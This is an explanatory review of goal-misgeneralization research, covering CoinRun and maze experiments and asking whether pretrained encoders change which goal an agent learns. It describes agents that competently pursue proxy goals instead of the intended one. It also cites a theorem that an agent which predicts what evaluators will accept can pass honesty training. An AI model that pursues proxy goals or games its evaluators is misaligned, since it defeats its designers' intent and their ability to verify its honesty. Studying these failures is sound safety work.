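# Do pretrained visual and language models change which goal an agent learns? Evidence from CoinRun, mazes and similar tests

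## The coin and maze tests, and the ways a pretrained model can enter an agent

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. If the coin is at the right end of every training level, "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" earn the same reward, and an agent can become an excellent player by learning either goal. Once the coin is somewhere else, the two goals require different behavior, and agents that learned the game from scratch mostly run past the coin. Many newer agents build on models already trained on large collections of images, text or both, and these models may recognize a coin before the agent has played a single level. It is an open question whether this changes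 the goal the agent learns, or only how well it sees and plays.

Most of the original experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and occasionally receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The policy is the part of the agent that picks the next action from what the agent observes. Nobody writes a goal into the policy, and researchers in this field use an agent's "goal" to mean what its actions reliably bring about. A proxy goal earns the same reward as the intended goal in training, but pursuing it later no longer achieves the intended goal. An agent can therefore learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralization, which it illustrates with the moved coin,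 from goal misspecification, where developers give the system an imperfect stand-in for what they want.

### Failing at the goal and failing at the game

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent scores badly in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent scores badly because it no longer does anything sensible. In their conference slides, they produce a failure of capability in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the images the agent receives.

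To make "acting capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes through its environment. One explanation treats the agent as pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other treats it as a mere device $d$ that maps observations to actions with no aim. Each gets a total probability, summed over all candidates with prior weights $\eta$:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R),\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

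A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)>p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average over its test paths. The same calculation ranks goals by how well they explain the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on hand-built paths in a 20-by-20 grid world. The calculated probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 for one that led competently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in the video games the diagnosis relies on watching what the agent does.

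The definition is also incomplete because it formalizes goal-directedness but not what counts as low reward, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. It therefore doesn't clearly classify an agent that collects, say, half of the displaced coins.

A second definition, from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), matters more for pretrained models. It also requires that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the test setting. A model counts as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to perform the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. If an agent runs past the coin because it recognizes coins only beside the end wall, Langosco and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization, and their paper opens with almost exactly this case. Shah and colleagues would count it only if quick tuning could get the agent to fetch the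 coin. Otherwise, the agent lacks a capability. A pretrained model that recognizes coins anywhere could therefore fix a problem that is goal misgeneralization under the wider definition but only a failure to recognize coins under the narrower one.

### One coin and two mazes

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a game with program-generated levels, to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with moving and stationary obstacles between them that kill on contact. A level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 steps, and only collecting the coin earns a reward. Cobbe and colleagues found that a deeper image network, IMPALA-CNN, played new levels better than a standard three-layer one. The coin was also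 at the far right in the test levels, so this improvement doesn't show whether the agents were pursuing the coin.

In the displaced-coin test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In testing, they put the coin at a random reachable place. The agent used an IMPALA-type network without the memory component. It trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each update to the policy small. With the coin displaced, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

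This behaviour fits both "reach the right end" and "go and touch the tall wall". To test the second description, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. However, the critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates when the agent stood just left of the wall. On a set of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had therefore learned different proxies, neither of them the coin, even though both were fed by the same image-processing layers.

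When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the displaced coin far more often, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues replicated the test with another training algorithm, a network with memory and ten separate training runs. They confirmed the original failure. Their agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so the coins it did get were accidental pickups. Coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level in training were enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in testing.

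In Maze I, a mouse must find a piece of cheese. The cheese is always in the top right corner during training but can be anywhere during testing. In testing, the agents went to the corner and ignored the cheese. Langosco and colleagues then let the training cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, which they gradually enlarged from size 1 to size 16. Performance on the fully randomized maze improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. They found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was no longer a perfect guide even in training.

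Maze II removes position as a cue by placing the training target, a yellow diagonal line, at random. The test maze contains a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent has to choose between matching the colour and matching the shape. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem). This is misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, but not if the goal was to collect yellow things. The training levels don't favour either interpretation. Later studies that repeated the test over many training runs show how much the choice between colour and shape can vary.

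*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the structure these tests share. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. It is distinguishing, by a margin $C$, if some proxy-optimal policy falls more than $C$ short of the best achievable return on the intended goal. The paper assumes that a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing, that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that training finds some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy that passes training, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and falls more than $\beta C$ short on the intended goal there. It can pass training because a policy that pursues the proxy loses return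 only in the distinguishing levels, so it loses at most $\alpha$ on average.

For the standard displaced-coin test $\alpha$ is zero, so the agent that runs right loses no reward. With random coins in 2% of levels it loses at most 0.2 points out of an average of 10, but that was enough to redirect the agents of Langosco and colleagues. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues note, the theorem shows that misgeneralization is possible but doesn't account for the agent's own leanings, called inductive biases. These biases decide between goals that training rewards equally or nearly equally, and a pretrained model might change them.

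### Encoders, pretraining and demonstrations

An agent that plays from images needs an encoder, which turns an image or text into numbers that the policy can use. In an agent trained from scratch, the encoder starts with random weights, and in the CoinRun experiments the reward was its only training signal. The coin always stood beside the wall in the training levels, so this signal did little to make the encoder represent the two separately.

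Pretraining means training a model on other data first. The agent's builders can then freeze the model, which keeps its weights fixed, or fine-tune it, which trains it further on data from the task. They can also freeze some parts and fine-tune others. *Where It Breaks* (2026) studied a Pac-Man agent built on a model that takes in images and text. The researchers first fine-tuned the visual part on mazes of several sizes while the language part stayed frozen. The model then transcribed the full map without error in 401 of 531 screenshots. Next they froze the visual part and fine-tuned the language part, and the count rose to 427. The choice between freezing and fine-tuning could affect goals as well as accuracy. A frozen encoder keeps the distinctions it learned in pretraining, though they may fit cartoon graphics badly. Fine-tuning can improve the fit, but if it uses only levels where coin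 and wall coincide, it might also weaken the encoder's distinction between them.

Several of the experiments with pretrained models replace reinforcement learning with imitation. The agent learns from recordings of an expert to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw, without any reward. *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2023) trained its CoinRun and maze agents this way. The ambiguity remains, since every demonstration that reaches the coin also reaches the right end. Imitation may even make it worse, because the experts were themselves reinforcement-learning agents trained on levels with the coin at the far right. They were probably heading for the right end, as the agents in the original CoinRun results were.

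The pretrained model that appears most often in this work is CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that both output vectors of the same length. During pretraining CLIP sees a very large number of pictures with their captions, and the training pushes the vectors of a picture and its own caption to point in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs to point apart. To score how well an image $o$ fits a sentence $x$, one runs each through its encoder and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

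$$s(o,x)=\frac{f_{\rm img}(o)\cdot f_{\rm txt}(x)}{\lVert f_{\rm img}(o)\rVert\,\lVert f_{\rm txt}(x)\rVert}$$

CLIP takes a frame of CoinRun and the sentence "The goal is to collect the coin." and returns a single score between −1 and 1, with a higher score meaning a better match. The score does not indicate where the coin is in the frame or which way to walk.

### Four places where pretraining can enter

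The most direct way to add a pretrained model to an agent is to use it as the policy's visual encoder, replacing the randomly initialized image network. Everything else, including the reward and the training levels, stays the same, so if the agent's choice between the coin and the right end of the level shifts, the shift must come from how the encoder represents the image. This comes closest to a clean test of whether pretraining changes the goal an agent learns. Even so, better play can be mistaken for a better goal, because an agent that dies less often also reaches more coins.

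Pretraining can also enter through the instruction. A text-conditioned policy receives a written instruction along with the image, and a pretrained text encoder turns the instruction into numbers. In the baseline that Kim and colleagues used, a pretrained image-text model called M3AE encodes the screen and the instruction together. In CoinRun, the instruction is the same in every training level, so a policy that ignores it and runs right fits the training data as well as one that follows it. The word "coin" in the instruction can help resolve this ambiguity only if the pretrained encoder already connects the word to the object and that connection survives training on the task.

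A pretrained model can instead supply the reward or other feedback. Kim and colleagues used CLIP's match between screen and instruction as a reward at every time step, and their policy also receives this signal in the test levels, where it can respond to a displaced coin. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses a language model's preferences to train a reward model, then resumes training a maze agent with the combined reward. Unlike a swapped encoder, the pretrained model in these designs adds information about what the designer wants. If such an agent finds the coin, the cause may be the extra signal rather than anything the policy has learned to represent.

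A pretrained model can enter an agent through the demonstrations the agent imitates. The visual agent in *ZeroHero* (2026) plays Crafter, a survival game, and all its parts, including the image encoder, start from random weights. It first imitates demonstrations and then improves by reinforcement learning, reaching 18.48 distinct achievements per episode, against 16.90 for GPT-6-Astra-Max playing from text. Strong play evidently does not require a pretrained encoder. But the demonstrations came from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a pretrained model that also had text descriptions of the game, so the small agent began by copying whatever that model tends to pursue in Crafter.

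Finally, the pretrained model can be all or most of the agent. Some robot policies take a model pretrained on images and text, add a component that outputs movements, and train the result on demonstrations. *APT* (2026) reports that such policies can rely on visual shortcuts and ignore the instruction. Agents built around a language model may not be trained on the task at all. They receive a goal in plain words, keep it in a readable file along with their plans and observations, and call the language model to decide what to do next.

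### The hypothesis and the objection

Pretraining might lead an agent to seek the coin by making that goal easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because the proxies rely on simpler features or on features the network already favours. An agent trained from scratch can learn to run right without any concept of a coin, but to seek the coin it must learn to detect coins from reward alone. A pretrained encoder may already represent the coin as an object, recognizable against any background and at any position, which would make seeking it much easier to learn. Shah and colleagues mention pretraining among the techniques that often make models more robust, though they did not test it on CoinRun.

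Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, make a stronger claim for agents built around a language model. They argue that in Maze II you can just tell such an agent whether colour or shape matters, and that it can distinguish the two even if they have always coincided in its experience.

The objection is that a pretrained encoder leaves the training signal as ambiguous as before, because a reward of 10 at the right end of the level still fits both goals. Langosco and colleagues describe their CoinRun and maze environments as underspecified in this sense, and conclude that misgeneralization is unavoidable there if the learning algorithm's inductive biases do not match the intended behaviour. A theorem about a related problem, how to train a system to report honestly what it believes, reaches a similar conclusion. *The Impossibility of Eliciting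 Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if every piece of feedback is correct, because an agent that predicts what the evaluators will accept passes the same training.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept this for ordinary reinforcement learning. They say that ambiguous training in Maze II did not determine how the agent should behave afterwards. Their solution is to tell the agent what the goal is, which adds information about the designer's intention. A pretrained visual encoder adds no such information, and can at most change which of the two goals is easier for the agent to learn.

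The objection rules out a guarantee, but it does not refute the hypothesis, which is about what agents tend to learn. Such tendencies are hard to predict from first principles. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats predicting an agent's later preferences from its training history as an unsolved problem, and studies it in a deliberately simple setting where agents learn to pursue one object or two objects in turn.

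The tendency may not always favour the intended goal. An encoder that has learned to recognize coins has presumably also learned to recognize walls and corners, so pretraining may make both the goal and the proxy easier to learn. In CoinRun, pretraining probably still helps more with the coin, since running right was already easy to learn. Maze II lacks this difference. A good encoder represents both "yellow" and "diagonal line", and the outcome depends on which of them it makes easier for the policy to use.

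## What a test score shows about the agent's goal

The usual score in the displaced-coin test is the share of levels in which the agent gets the coin. A pretrained encoder can raise that score without changing the agent's goal, because an agent that survives longer on its way to the right end runs into the coin in more levels.

### Four ways a test level can end

An agent may go out of its way to get the coin, or touch it by accident while heading for the right-hand end of the level, and the coin rate counts both. A low coin rate can mean that the agent often misses the coin because it is pursuing the proxy goal of reaching the end, or that it often dies or gets stuck before reaching either.

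A simple model shows what is needed to separate these. Suppose an agent pursues the coin in a share $g$ of the test levels and the right end in the others. Let $s$ be its success rate when it pursues the coin, and let $a$ be its accidental pickup rate, which is how often it touches the coin anyway when it ignores it. Its coin rate $C$ is then

$$C = g\,s+(1-g)\,a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g=\frac{C-a}{s-a}.$$

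Only $g$ describes the agent's goal. A better encoder can raise $s$ and $a$ by helping the agent see pits and monsters, which raises $C$ even if $g$ does not change. Working out $g$ therefore requires measuring $a$ and $s$ separately for each agent. Real agents' behavior may not divide neatly into coin-seeking and end-seeking levels, but any description of their goals has to account for the same three quantities.

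Langosco and colleagues measured capability failures and goal failures separately. They counted how often the agent died or got stuck on training levels, where the coin was typically at the right end, and how often it missed the coin and reached the end on test levels with displaced coins. Because the first rate comes from different levels, it can't be combined with the second rate and the coin rate to account for every test episode, and it doesn't show how often agents died on the test levels. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* takes all its outcomes from the same episodes. For every pair of objects, it runs an agent through 100 mazes and records which object the agent reaches first, or whether it reaches neither within 200 steps.

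### The invisible coin

To estimate accidental pickups, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see. An agent can't steer towards an invisible coin, so every hit is an accident. This gave them a reference rate for a policy that misgeneralizes completely.

Even the agent trained with the coin always at the right end misgeneralized somewhat less often than this reference policy, perhaps because the sight of the coin attracted it slightly. But misgeneralization here means missing the coin *and* reaching the end, so dying more often would also lower the rate. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, hiding the coin barely changed the score, which suggests that any attraction was weak.

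The invisible coin is a good control because the agent's skill stays the same. If the same agent plays the same levels with the coin visible and then invisible, the difference in pickups is the effect of seeing the coin. That difference could be negative if the agent treated the coin as an obstacle and jumped over it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* proposes a related reference point for AI agents in general, called orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. An agent's result with the coin invisible is also unrelated to where the coin is, though it still reflects how well the agent plays.

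A test can hide the coin, which removes the agent's reason to go anywhere but the end, or it can guarantee that the agent gets the coin. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the second kind of test to define intention: if an agent would behave the same way when an outcome was guaranteed, it did not act to bring that outcome about. The standard CoinRun agent doesn't change its behaviour when the coin is guaranteed, so by this definition it never intended to get the coin, even in the training levels where it always got it. An agent trained with coins in many places passes the test, because it stops heading for the end if the coin is directly in front of it.

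### How much of a 59% coin rate is accidental

A study of a different remedy shows most clearly how often an agent can pick up the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 *CoinRun* levels with the coin at the right end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. Taken alone, that score could be mistaken for evidence that the agent pursues the coin more often than not.

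The baseline agent had learned nothing and switched at random between three actions: move right, jump right, and move right and down. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels, so more than half of the displaced coins evidently lay where an agent that only goes right would hit them. In news coverage, Kahn (2023), *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, called it an agent that performed random actions. That description makes the score hard to understand because it leaves out that every action moved the agent right.

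The standard agent was thus only 3.63 points ahead of an agent with no goal beyond its built-in drift to the right. With 50,000 levels, the margin of error on its coin rate is about 0.4 points, so chance in which levels were drawn probably doesn't explain the lead. Armstrong and colleagues consider it plausible that the standard agent was simply better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. Its behaviour in one level supports this, as it ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

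The paper's own method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), is designed to identify the different goals that fit the training rewards. The agent first trains as usual. It then explores 50 levels with displaced coins, where it receives no reward. It moves mainly right and saves the images from its first 50 time steps in each level. ACE compares these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produces two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end of the level and one for getting the coin. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it produces the candidates.

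A "prudent" version of the agent maximizes the average of the two candidate rewards. It got the coin in 65.42% of levels, 9.92 points above the baseline. The paper's "more than two-fold" improvement is the ratio of 9.92 to 3.63, which is 2.7. In another version, a person looks at one typical image for each candidate and picks the right reward. The agent then trains on that reward for 100,000 steps in levels with displaced coins. It reached 71.70%, 16.20 points above the baseline.

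Subtracting the baseline is clearly better than using raw coin rates, but using a single baseline for all agents assumes that they would all hit the same number of coins by accident. A trained agent that ignores coins probably hits more of them than one that falls into the first pit, and the ratios are very sensitive to this difference. If a skilled agent that ignored coins would get 58% of them, the standard agent's lead would shrink to 1.13 points and the prudent agent's to 7.42, and the "two-fold" improvement would become more than six-fold without any change in behaviour. If the skilled rate were 59.13%, the standard agent would have no lead and a ratio would be meaningless. The differences between the trained agents are easier to interpret. The prudent agent scored 6.29 points higher than the standard agent, and the version with human feedback scored 12.57 points higher.

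Better play could also account for some of these differences, since the ACE agent had practised in levels like the test levels. But this extra practice was only a two-thousandth of the original training, and better play doesn't explain how the agent's behaviour changed. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping at the wall, the ACE agent turned round and went back for the coin. In another, monsters kept the standard agent on the left, while the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin in front of the monsters. These examples are stronger evidence of a new goal than the rise in the coin rate, though the paper doesn't report how often the agent behaved this way.

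ACE does not test pretraining, and its results aren't directly comparable with those of an agent that first sees displaced coins in the test. Kahn reports that Stuart Armstrong saw good progress with half of the 50 levels, and that the company was aiming for an agent that needs none. A pretrained encoder would have to work under that harder condition if it never saw a displaced coin in training.

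### Levels that force a choice

Many accidental pickups happen in levels that don't distinguish between the possible goals, such as those where the coin lies on the only route to the right end. These levels provide no evidence about the agent's goal, no matter how many the test includes.

Mazes make it easier to find the levels that force a choice. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of the cheese-seeking agents of Langosco and colleagues, which was trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5-by-5 region. These mazes have no loops, so the mouse has exactly one shortest path to the cheese and one to the corner. The decision square is the square where the two paths split. If the cheese lies on the path to the corner, the maze has no decision square.

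Mini and colleagues started with 10,000 random mazes and discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the training region. This left 5,239, so nearly half of a random test set would have been of little use for this question. In the remaining mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. That is a high rate for an agent known for ignoring cheese, and accidental pickups on the way to the corner can't explain it.

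The agent's choice depended on the distances in the maze. Two distances between the decision square and the cheese, and one between the cheese and the corner, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always predicting that it would was 71.4% accurate. Straight-line distance from the decision square mattered even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps along the path. They conclude that the agent has several goals and that seeing the cheese nearby activates one of them. A test that places the cheese near the decision square more often would therefore give the same agent a higher score. Two studies can report different scores for agents with identical goals if they place their targets differently.

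Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network. About halfway through it, 11 of 128 channels, each a grid of numbers computed from the image, tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. Values from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in only 11%. So the network represented the cheese's position and used that information, but the agent still failed to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes. Evidence that a pretrained encoder represents the coin clearly is therefore not enough to show that the agent will pursue it.

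### Scoring the proxy as well as the goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues went furthest in separating goals from skill. They built three small grid worlds, each with one generator for non-distinguishing levels and another for mostly distinguishing ones. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese and the proxy is the top left corner. In the second, the proxy is a dish that lies under the cheese in non-distinguishing levels and somewhere else in distinguishing ones. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests and may learn to value the keys for their own sake.

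They measured every agent in three ways:

- the return on the true goal in 256 distinguishing levels, where return is the total reward with a small discount for delay
- the return the agent would have earned in distinguishing levels if the proxy had been the goal, although no agent ever trained on this reward
- the return on the true goal in 256 non-distinguishing levels, as a check that the agent can play.

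An agent with low true return in distinguishing levels may be unable to navigate them. But if its proxy return there is high, and it also does well in ordinary levels, it is competently pursuing the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found this pattern after standard training whenever distinguishing levels were too rare in the training data. They did eight training runs per setting in the cheese-in-the-corner world and report the standard error of the mean, so readers can see whether a difference is larger than the variation between runs.

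The check on ordinary levels also revealed a problem that scores from distinguishing levels alone would not have shown. Some agents in the key-and-chest world trained only on levels with many keys and few chests. They did not perform well on levels with few keys and many chests, which they had never seen.

True return has a ceiling as well as a floor. Even a perfect agent scores below the maximum because the random walls sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use agents trained only on distinguishing levels as a guide to the best achievable result. The expert-normalized scores in the image-text experiments on CoinRun also adjust for a ceiling, but dividing by an expert's success rate doesn't remove the accidental pickups.

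For CoinRun, their method should also record the order in which the agent reaches the coin and the end of the level. In the dish world, touching either the cheese or the dish ends the episode, so the mouse has to choose. In the corner world, reaching the corner doesn't end the episode, so a mouse can visit the corner first and then fetch the cheese, earning both rewards. Reaching the end of a CoinRun level doesn't end the episode either, as the ACE agent showed when it turned back at the wall.

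### Two invented comparisons

This table uses invented figures to show how coin rates can mislead. Each row describes an agent with a different encoder. The first three columns of figures add up to 100% of the agent's test levels, and the last column gives the share of coins it would hit if they were invisible.

| Invented agent | Gets the coin | Reaches the end without it | Dies or gets stuck | Hits an invisible coin |
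|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, mostly ignores coins | 60% | 35% | 5% | 57% |
| Clumsy, mostly seeks coins | 60% | 10% | 30% | 35% |
| Trained from scratch | 45% | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Pretrained encoder | 54% | 42% | 4% | 54% |

The skilled and the clumsy agent have the same coin rate. The skilled agent runs to the end without the coin in 35% of levels, and seeing the coin adds only 3 points to its pickup rate. Seeing the coin adds 25 points to the clumsy agent's pickup rate, but that agent often dies on the way. Suppose the skilled agent would succeed in 95% of levels if it always pursued the coin, and the clumsy one in 70%. By the formula above, the skilled agent then pursues the coin in about 8% of levels and the clumsy one in about 71%. A reader who saw only the coin rates would conclude that the choice of encoder made no difference.

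The last two agents illustrate the opposite mistake. Neither is seeking the coin, since each hits exactly as many coins when they are invisible, but a paper might present the pretrained encoder's increase in coin rate from 45% to 54% as a 20% improvement in goal generalization. The encoder cuts deaths from 20% to 4%, so the agent gets further along the same route. The agent also reaches the end without the coin more often, 42% of the time instead of 35%, because it is better at pursuing the proxy.

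### What a fair comparison of encoders would measure

Two agents that differ only in their encoders should have the same training levels, the same amount of training and no practice with displaced coins unless both get it. Beyond that, a comparison needs:

- **All outcomes from the same test levels.** This means coins collected, ends reached without the coin, deaths and timeouts, along with whether the agent reached the coin or the end first.
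- **An invisible-coin rate for each agent.** A shared baseline, such as one that always moves right, doesn't allow for differences in skill.
- **Results on levels where the coin matters.** In CoinRun, these could be levels in which a reference agent that runs right usually misses the coin. They should be the same for every encoder, and the results should show how far the coin was from the usual route.
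- **Results on new levels with the coin at the right end.** These show how much the encoder improves play when the goal and the proxy coincide.
- **A version of each agent trained on randomly placed coins.** It gives an estimate of $s$, the success rate of an agent that does pursue the coin. If even this version does badly, the encoder may be unable to support coin-seeking, and a failure in the main test says little about which goal the agent would otherwise have learned.
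- **Several training runs per encoder.** Testing one agent on 50,000 levels gives a precise figure for that agent, but another run with the same encoder might learn a different goal.

The most direct evidence that an encoder had changed the goal would be a larger gap between how often the agent collects visible and invisible coins, and fewer runs past the coin to the end of the level, with a similar death rate. If the death rate also falls, the collection rate for invisible coins shows how much of the improvement comes from better play.

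## Which goal agents learn without pretraining

We can attribute a change in an agent's goal to a pretrained encoder only if the change is larger than the usual difference between two agents trained in the same way. A number called the random seed sets a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on, so the same code can produce different agents. How much their goals differ depends on which goals the training does not rule out.

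Training runs tend to produce similar behaviour when the proxy is a place. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across seeds, and the CoinRun failure also appeared in a replication. A place can also persist as a proxy when some training levels contradict it. In the grid worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents kept heading for the corner until about 10% of training levels had the cheese somewhere else. When the proxy was the dish that the cheese usually lay on, agents learned to follow the cheese once about 1% of levels separated the two. The network and training algorithm were the same, so the tenfold difference must come from the worlds and their proxies.

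Seeds also affect skill, so coin rates can differ between runs that learned the same goal. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents that learned to reach goals on an 8-by-8 grid differed only in their seed and had similar results in training, but their test success ranged from 26% to 67%.

### A thousand agents and a yellow line

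In Maze II, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) followed this up in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and testing them in more than 10 million episodes. Their study provides the best measurements of how the random seed affects which goal an agent learns.

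They simplified it partly because the original has a flaw. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent. In their sample of levels, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. The original agent may have chosen the gem in some levels because it couldn't see the line.

The new maze is always 5 by 5 and has no dead ends, so neither object can block the only route to the other. The objects have pure colours, and touching either one ends the episode. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels and recorded how often it reached one object before the other and how many steps it took. A trained agent needs about 4 steps on average, and a random agent needs 96. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers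 count reaching one object first in 80% of levels as a full preference for it.

The first 100 agents all learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seed. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one and tested the same agents again. Many preferred the green line, others still preferred the gem, and most were as skilled as before. A researcher who trained one agent and ran only the green test could have reported a preference for shape or for colour, depending on the seed. The red test would have shown little of this variation, because most agents preferred the gem in it.

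### Colour channels

The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line appears in two of the grids, and an agent can learn to find it through either for the same reward. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the red grid went for the yellow gem, and that those relying on the green grid went for the green line. If so, the apparent preference for shape results largely from an arbitrary choice between the two grids.

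To check this, they removed the background textures, whose colours are unevenly spread over the three channels, and trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The red and green lines then gave much more similar results when tested against the gem. When choosing between a red and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines explained 56% of the variation between agents in the choice between the yellow gem and the red line ($R^2=0.56$).

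The channel account is incomplete. A yellow gem is also visible in the green grid, so an agent that relies on green and still prefers the green line is probably responding to shape as well. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned both the shape and a colour. The hardest result to explain comes from 100 agents trained to reach a red line on black, which is visible only in the red grid. Given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem. The yellow line looks just like the training target in the red grid, so an agent that used only this grid should, if anything, have preferred the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected no misgeneralization here and do not explain the result.

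### Rare agents and ordinary spread

A white line is visible in the red, green and blue channels, which gives agents more ways to learn the same task. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and gave each agent 11 choices. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Two others did not prefer a white line to a yellow one, even though they had trained on white, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Another performed worse than a random agent when both lines were a single primary colour.

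This is the basis for the paper's claim that outliers occur on a scale of 1 in 500. The figure is very rough, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, so they were likely to find something. Agent-439's preference seems real, though, since it held over 1,000 levels.

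The ordinary spread between runs is a bigger problem for comparing encoders than the outliers are. Suppose half of all runs choose the line in 80% of levels and the other half choose it in 20%. These figures are invented but resemble the split in the green test. The standard deviation between runs is then 30 percentage points. The difference between two encoders' averages has a standard error of about 24 points with three runs per encoder, and about 9.5 points with 20. An apparent effect of pretraining on colour or shape preferences could easily be due to chance if it rests on a few runs. The spread is probably smaller in CoinRun, because agents trained from scratch mostly learn to run right.

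### Preferences among 24 objects

Ramanauskas and Şimşek held the training task fixed and varied the seed. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Brown and Young instead varied what the agents trained on and asked whether this history predicts what the agents pursue later.

Their agents are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small learned filters. All start from random weights and learn by PPO in 8-by-8 mazes. The 12 training objects are crosses, pluses, diamonds and rings in black, red or blue. Some agents train to reach a single object, while others train on one object and then another. Some training mazes also contain a distractor, an object that isn't the goal. The main analysis covers 108 of the 298 agents. For testing, Brown and Young added the colour green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond,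 which makes 24 objects and 276 possible pairs.

They first checked whether each agent's choices were coherent enough to call preferences. For this they used Elo scores, the rating system known from chess. Each object gets a score $V$ for each agent, and the predicted probability that the agent chooses A over B is

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairings and used them to predict the rest. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. An agent whose preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), or changed with every pairing, would not be this predictable.

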